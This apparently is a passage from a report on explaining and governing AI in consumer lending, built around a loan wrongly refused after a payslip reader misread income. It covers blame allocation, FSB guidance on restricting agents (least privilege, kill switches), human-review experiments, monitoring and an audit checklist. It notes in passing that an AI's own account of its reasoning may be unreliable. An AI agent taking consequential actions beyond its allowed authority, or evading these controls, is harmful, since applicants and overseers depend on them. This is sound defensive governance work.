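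Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that existing model risk guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect. Other official documents partly fill that gap. For example, Singapore's principles for AI in finance call for channels through which people can ask about a decision, appeal it and have it reviewed. Such a channel would have helped the refused applicant even if the lender understood nothing about its reader.

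### Responsibility for the refused loan

The earlier Shapley calculation assigned half of the causal responsibility to each of the two faults behind the refusal, the misread payslip and the missing comparison. The vendor and the agent team do not necessarily share the blame equally, because blame also depends on what each party promised and what it could have prevented.

Suppose the vendor promised that its reader would copy 99.9% of incomes correctly. With 50,000 applications a year, the lender accepted about 50 wrong incomes a year when it signed the contract. If the refused applicant's payslip was one of those 50, the vendor kept its promise, and the lender has to answer for letting the errors reach the classifier unchecked. If the reader instead misreads 1% of payslips, it would produce about 500 wrong incomes a year, and the vendor would have to answer for the additional 450.

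The contract can include a test to tell the two cases apart. The lender could run 1,000 payslips with known incomes through the reader and reject any version that makes more than three mistakes. A reader with an error rate of 0.1% would pass about 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass about 1% of the time.

| Party | What it controlled | What it should answer for | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
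| Reader vendor | The reading model and its updates | Errors beyond the promised rate; changes it did not announce | Lender |
| Agent team | The agent's instructions and tools | Sending the classifier an income that the bank feed contradicted | Lender's management |
| Classifier's owner | The formula and the inputs it accepts | Accepting an income without a verified source | Lender's management |
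| Reviewer, if there is one | The final confirmation | Approving a refusal despite a contradiction on the screen | Lender's management |
| Lender | The choice and arrangement of all the parts | The wrongful refusal and the misleading reason in the letter | Applicant and supervisor |

The agent team is the most responsible inside the lender, because an instruction to compare the two figures would probably have sent the case to staff. The classifier's owner is less responsible, because the score was correct and the flaw was accepting an income that nobody had verified.

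The original run had no reviewer, so whoever let the agent refuse applicants on its own should answer for the part that cannot be explained. If the lender now adds a reviewer, that person should be responsible only for what they could catch from the evidence on the screen in the time they have to read it. A reviewer who confirms the refusal after seeing a payslip for $4,200 beside a recorded income of $2,400 has made a serious mistake, but one who confirms it after seeing only a score of 37.5 has not.

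The applicant should not have to work through this table. The lender chose and assembled the parts, so it should correct the decision first and then recover any costs from the vendor.

These assignments depend on the lender being able to show that the income was wrong, not on knowing why the reader swapped the digits. The lender could not show such an error with an opaque fraud score. Before the lender uses such a score, a named executive should accept responsibility for every refusal it causes, including those nobody can explain. If no executive will, the lender should not use the score to refuse anyone.

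## Choosing controls and assembling the file

A lender that cannot explain a component can leave it out. Less drastically, it can move the decision into a readable model, restrict what the component may do, test its results, or have staff review them.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft in June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It suggests that firms adopt a more explainable system where feasible and otherwise consider "compensating controls", such as tighter limits on use, extra testing and closer human oversight. If those controls leave too much risk, it suggests considering a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse. Firms can choose among the practices, which are not binding. According to Lai's *FSB releases guidance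 for responsible AI adoption* (2026), the FSB released its report, with 12 practices, in October.

### Readable decisions about text

The loan pipeline loses little by using the readable option. The language model copies figures that software can check against the payslip, and a scorecard or an additive model makes the decision. Rudin's case for readable models is strongest for structured data like this.

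It is harder to keep a decision readable when the evidence is itself text. A small business might apply with a two-page description of its plans, which no scorecard can read. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, propose an "Agentic Classification Tree", a decision tree whose questions are ordinary sentences that a language model answers. The method builds the tree as follows:

1. Start with a neutral question that does not reveal the task, and have a language model answer yes or no for every training example.
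2. Measure how well the answers separate the two classes.
3. Show a language model some examples that the question sorted correctly and some that it sorted incorrectly, and ask what distinguishes them.
4. Use the feedback to rewrite the question, repeat this 10 or 20 times, and keep the version that separates the classes best.
5. Do the same within each branch, until the tree is two to four questions deep.

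The measure in the second step is Gini impurity, 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of the two classes in a group. It is 0 when everyone in the group belongs to one class and 0.5 when the classes are equal. Suppose 50 of 100 past business borrowers defaulted. The answer to "Does the plan depend on a single customer?" is yes for 40 borrowers, of whom 30 defaulted, and no for the other 60, of whom 20 defaulted. The two groups have impurities of 0.375 and 0.444, so the split reduces impurity from 0.5 to a weighted average of 0.417.

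Grari and colleagues tested the method on five sets of texts with four small language models. The table gives average accuracy. The second column shows the best of three ways of prompting a language model directly, and the third shows the better of two methods that build rules from individual words. The last column shows the results when a language model tags each text with concepts and a small decision tree uses the tags to classify it.

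| Task | Agentic tree | Direct prompting | Word rules | Tags and small tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis from symptoms | 72.8% | 65.1% | 80.2% | 64.7% |
| Spam emails | 99.0% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Attempts to evade a chatbot's safety rules | 93.4% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 75.1% |
| Bank customers about to leave | 65.2% | 54.1% | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Film reviews | 95.1% | 95.2% | 75.2% | 58.1% |

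The agentic tree beat direct prompting on four of the five tasks and almost matched it on the fifth, so the readable structure did not reduce accuracy. Word rules did better on two tasks, but they are hard to read. One rule, for example, tests whether a weighted count of the word "nasal" is at most 0.238. With GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest of the four models, the agentic tree's accuracy on tuberculosis rose to 82.3%, higher than that of the word rules.

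A lender should still be cautious, because accuracy was 65.2% on the task closest to lending, predicting which bank customers will leave. That is far too low for refusing anyone a loan. The tree is also only partly readable, because an opaque model answers each question. On the tuberculosis texts, a case passed through about three questions on average. If each answer were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right only 86% of the time. But a loan officer can check each answer separately against the business plan, which is an advantage over free-form reasoning.

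In the test behind the poor results in the last column, the language model also chose which concepts to extract, so those results are weak evidence against using language models only for extraction. A lender that asks for gross monthly pay has already decided what to extract, and the payslip contains the correct figure.

### Restricting the agent

The loan agent had more power than it needed. Once the classifier has produced a score, ordinary software can route the case by comparing that score with 55. The lender can therefore remove the refusal tool and leave the agent to gather documents, call the other models and send difficult cases to staff.

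The FSB draft includes a security principle called "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Under the draft, firms also define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. For example, payments above a certain value might need approval from two people. A "kill switch" lets staff halt the agent completely or hand its work back to people in stages.

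Limits like these work even if nobody understands the agent, because they apply whatever it decides. But they don't improve its decisions about what evidence to collect. An agent that cannot refuse an application could still close it as incomplete, with much the same effect on the applicant, so the lender should require approval for that action as well. However, every approval takes staff time and delays honest applicants.

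### Testing results instead of reasons

Many firms would rather show supervisors how well a system performs than how it works. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought traditional model validation could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of whole systems. These firms would benefit from lighter explanation duties, but their practical point is sound, because a lender learns more about its payslip reader by testing it on 1,000 payslips than from any available account of its internals.

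Such tests are convincing only if the lender sets the pass marks before running them. The FSB draft generally favours thresholds set before a firm sees any outputs, but acknowledges that this may be difficult for agents. It also describes a large international bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model did not consistently beat the bank's existing non-AI model, its training data did not represent the data it would be used on, and its complexity made it harder to assess. The bank postponed the new model and kept the existing one. If a lender has never postponed or rejected a model after testing, its tests may be too lenient.

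Monitoring continues the tests after launch. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which halt a model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. Suppose the lender handles 200 applications a day and normally refuses 30% of them, or about 60. Refusals would rarely reach 80 by chance, so the lender could suspend automatic refusals when they do. If a faulty update to the reader caused 20 extra refusals a day, the breaker would probably trip within a day or two. However, a reader that misreads one income in a thousand would produce only one wrong income every five days, which is too few to trip the breaker, so this kind of breaker would not have caught the refused applicant's case.

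Outcome testing has a more basic weakness in lending, because the lender finds out whether approved applicants repay but not whether those it refused would have. If a model wrongly refuses the same kind of applicant every time, the repayment figures can still look excellent. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and track their repayments, but some of those loans will fail, which harms the borrowers as well as the lender.

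### What human reviewers catch

Regulators have begun to doubt the most familiar control, adding a human reviewer. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. Firms at the Bank of England roundtables also saw agents as a challenge to human-in-the-loop oversight. An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything for a person to approve. In its June draft, the FSB still lists human approval of every decision as a form of oversight and suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims.

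Experiments support some of the doubts. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the inputs and the result. Those who saw how a model with few inputs worked were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing how a model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

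Explanations can also make people trust an AI too much. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint results. The dermatology experiment with cited sources had similar results.

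Making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion seems to reduce over-reliance more than simple explanations do. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study of 199 participants. One of their designs had people decide before seeing the AI's answer. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so staff preference is a poor guide for a lender choosing a review screen.

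None of these three experiments tested loan officers checking real files, and a trained officer may do better. Still, their results suggest a way to design the payslip check. The officer reads the payslip and types in the monthly pay before the screen shows the recorded income. Software then compares the two figures, so an officer who has typed $4,200 cannot easily confirm a recorded $2,400 out of habit.

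The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It advises firms to reward the quality of reviewers' decisions and to investigate those who approve everything. But a high approval rate could mean either a careless reviewer or a good system. The lender can distinguish the two by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 50 files with wrong incomes into the normal work and reviewers catch 45. The true detection rate is then probably between 79% and 96%.

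The same method can test whether an explanation helps. The lender would give half its reviewers a Shapley chart with the documents and the other half only the documents, then compare what share of the planted errors each group catches. It would need about 200 planted errors in each group to reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 90%.

### Less explanation for better performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, would let firms use some models that fall short of explainability standards. A model would qualify only if its explainability gap were limited and it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. Regulators would also consider how risky the use was. Developers might have to show this improvement against rival models in a variety of scenarios.

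The waiver would come with safeguards. Firms might have to test outputs often for consistency, sometimes with outside testers, and monitor them continuously. They might also need stronger data governance, more human oversight and circuit breakers. If a model could seriously affect customers or the firm's soundness, the firm would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a flaw appeared. For models that help set a bank's minimum capital, regulators could allow their use only for certain kinds of exposure, or apply a stricter floor to the result.

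The best argument for this position is that a less accurate model also harms people. Suppose a readable model wrongly refuses 1,000 creditworthy applicants a year and an opaque one wrongly refuses 800. Requiring the readable model would then deny loans to 200 more creditworthy people a year, and none of them would know that a better model existed.

Other officials and researchers would exclude unexplained systems from high-stakes decisions. The Emirati rule on third-party models and Rudin both come close to this view. The international guidance for insurance supervisors that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise is milder. Under it, insurers could deploy only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

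This side can reply that the proposed safeguards mostly measure consistency and average performance. A model that refuses the same creditworthy people every time would pass any repeatability test. The lender never sees how refused applicants would have repaid, so an applicant who can contest the reasons for a refusal may be the only person able to expose the mistake. An opaque model removes that chance for everyone it refuses.

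Measuring the true gain in accuracy and the share of wrongful refusals that explanations help to correct would settle much of the disagreement. To measure the gain in accuracy, the lender could run both models on the same applications, approve a random sample of the cases on which they disagree, and see who repays. In the example above, the readable model starts with 200 more wrongful refusals than the opaque one. It would end up with fewer if its explanations led the lender to reverse more than 20% of its 1,000 wrongful refusals, assuming none of the opaque model's were reversed. The lender would need to measure that percentage, because it depends on what the letters contain and how easily applicants can appeal.

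The measurements would not persuade someone who believes that every refused applicant deserves a reason, whatever the totals. US consumer lending law already requires lenders to give reasons. Even if a supervisor waived its own explainability standard, the lender would still have to give accurate principal reasons under Regulation B.

The two positions are closer on language models than they first appear, because Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of explainability may limit these models to low-risk activities. Neither position gives much support for letting a language model refuse borderline applicants on its own. For the loan pipeline, the sensible choice is a readable classifier, unless an opaque one is much more accurate on the lender's own applicants and its reasons pass the tests. The opaque payslip reader can stay, because the lender can check every figure it produces.

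### A rule to hold conflicting incomes

One simple rule would have stopped the wrongful refusal. The lender holds a case for staff if

|P − B| > 0.1 × B

where P is the monthly income from the payslip and B is the monthly income from the bank feed. For the refused applicant, P was $2,400 and B was $4,200. The difference of $1,800 is far above the permitted $420, so a member of staff would have opened the payslip and corrected the income, and the application would have passed.

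As the replays suggested, ordinary software rather than the agent should apply the rule, before the classifier runs. The rule should also hold a case if the bank feed is missing, and it should apply to likely approvals, because misreading an income as too high could leave someone with a loan they cannot afford.

The lender should compare take-home pay with the deposits that look like wages, because most wages arrive after tax. The refused applicant's deposits happened to equal gross pay, but if the lender compared deposits with gross pay, someone with gross pay of $4,200 and take-home pay of $3,300 would trigger the rule every month. The lender should use gross pay only in the arithmetic check on the payslip.

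Even then, bonuses and changes of job will cause false alarms. If one application in ten triggers the rule, staff will have 5,000 cases a year to check, which takes about 417 hours at five minutes each. Checking all 50,000 would take ten times as long. If the reader makes 50 mistakes a year, reviewers who checked every file would see one error per thousand files. If they checked only the held cases and the rule caught most of the errors, they would see about one per hundred, and would be more likely to stay alert because errors came up more often.

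The rule misses small errors that matter near the pass mark. Suppose an applicant with the same debts and payment record earns $3,700, and the reader records $3,400. The difference is 8%, but it lowers the score from 56 to 53 and turns an approval into a refusal. The lender can catch such cases by scoring each application with both incomes and holding it if the decisions differ.

### The completed file

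An organization can build its compliance file from records it already keeps. Gigiu proposes that hospitals add explanation results to their existing safety records. An analysis of which inputs matter most would go into the hazard log, explanations of individual cases into the risk management file, and later results into the monitoring reports. A lender could likewise put its classifier tests in the validation report and its planted-error results in staff supervision records, then use one table to show where each is kept.

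Gigiu also recommends monitoring the explanations for drift. If debt is normally the first reason in 60% of refusals and the share jumps to 75% in a month, the applicants may have changed, or the reader may have started to misread incomes. Either change would take months to show up in the repayment figures.

The table completes the file for the loan pipeline, with the restrictions described above in place. It combines American and European duties, so a lender would delete those that do not apply to it. The pass marks are suggestions. The last column gives job titles, but the real file should name the people who hold them.

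| Component | Duty | Explanation method | Test and pass mark | Remaining gap | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip reader | Keep the information used (Regulation B); hold accurate data (GDPR) | Exact quotation and its position on the payslip | 1,000 payslips with known incomes; at most three errors | Nobody knows why it misreads a figure | Source check and 10% rule | Head of document processing |
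| Classifier | Accurate principal reasons (Regulation B); how the data affected the result (GDPR) | Readable formula; Shapley values with income and debt grouped | Restoring the first reason's inputs gives the largest improvement in 95% of refusals | Its reasons are false if an input is false | Accepts only incomes that passed the checks | Head of credit models |
| Agent | Automatic logs and an account of the system's role (AI Act) | Complete trace, with replay | 300 test files with missing or conflicting documents; none reaches the classifier | Its choice of steps remains partly unexplained | No power to refuse or close a case | Head of lending operations |
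| Letter writer | Accurate reasons in the notice (Regulation B) | Comparison with the classifier's reason codes | 100 letters with a planted false reason and 100 correct ones; at least 98 caught, at most five false alarms | Subtle changes of meaning | Software inserts the codes and the recorded income; a fixed letter replaces any failed draft | Head of customer letters |
| Reviewer of held cases | Human intervention (GDPR); effective oversight (AI Act) | Written reason, with both documents on the screen | 50 planted errors each quarter; at least 45 caught | Tiredness and habit | Officer enters the pay before seeing the recorded income | Head of underwriting |
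| Whole pipeline | Main elements of the decision (AI Act) | Linked records from document to letter | 50 random refusals each quarter; staff can trace every figure to its source | Forged documents that agree with one another | Appeals, circuit breaker and kill switch | Chief risk officer |

The agent's pass mark allows no failures because ordinary software enforces the checks. If all 300 files pass, the lender can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for files of that kind is below about 1%.

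### An auditor's questions

An auditor should begin by choosing a real refusal at random and asking someone who did not build the system to trace it from the letter back to the documents. The FSB draft assigns monitoring after launch to staff who took no part in the design, and the same separation makes the audit more useful.

| Question | Answer that should fail the file |
|---|---|
| Where did this applicant's income come from? | "The model extracted it", with no document, or with a document that shows another figure |
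| How do you know that the reasons in this letter are accurate? | A chart of the inputs that matter most across all applicants |
| When did you set the pass marks? | After the test results came in |
| How well did a simpler model do on the same applications? | Nobody built one |
| Which version of the reader handled this case, and when did you last test it? | The vendor updates it automatically and the lender keeps no record |
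| What happens if the payslip and the bank feed disagree? | The agent uses its judgement |
| How many planted errors did reviewers catch last quarter? | "They agree with the system 99.8% of the time" |
| Who can stop the pipeline today, and when did they last practise? | A committee that meets next month |
| How many refusals did you reverse after a complaint, and what did you change? | None, because applicants have no way to complain about a recorded figure |
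| Who answers for the refusals that nobody can fully explain? | The vendor |

The auditor should also ask why the reader misread $4,200 as $2,400. "We don't know" is an acceptable answer if the lender can show how often such errors occur and which check now catches them. The auditor should fail the file if the only source for a confident explanation is the language model's own account of what it did.
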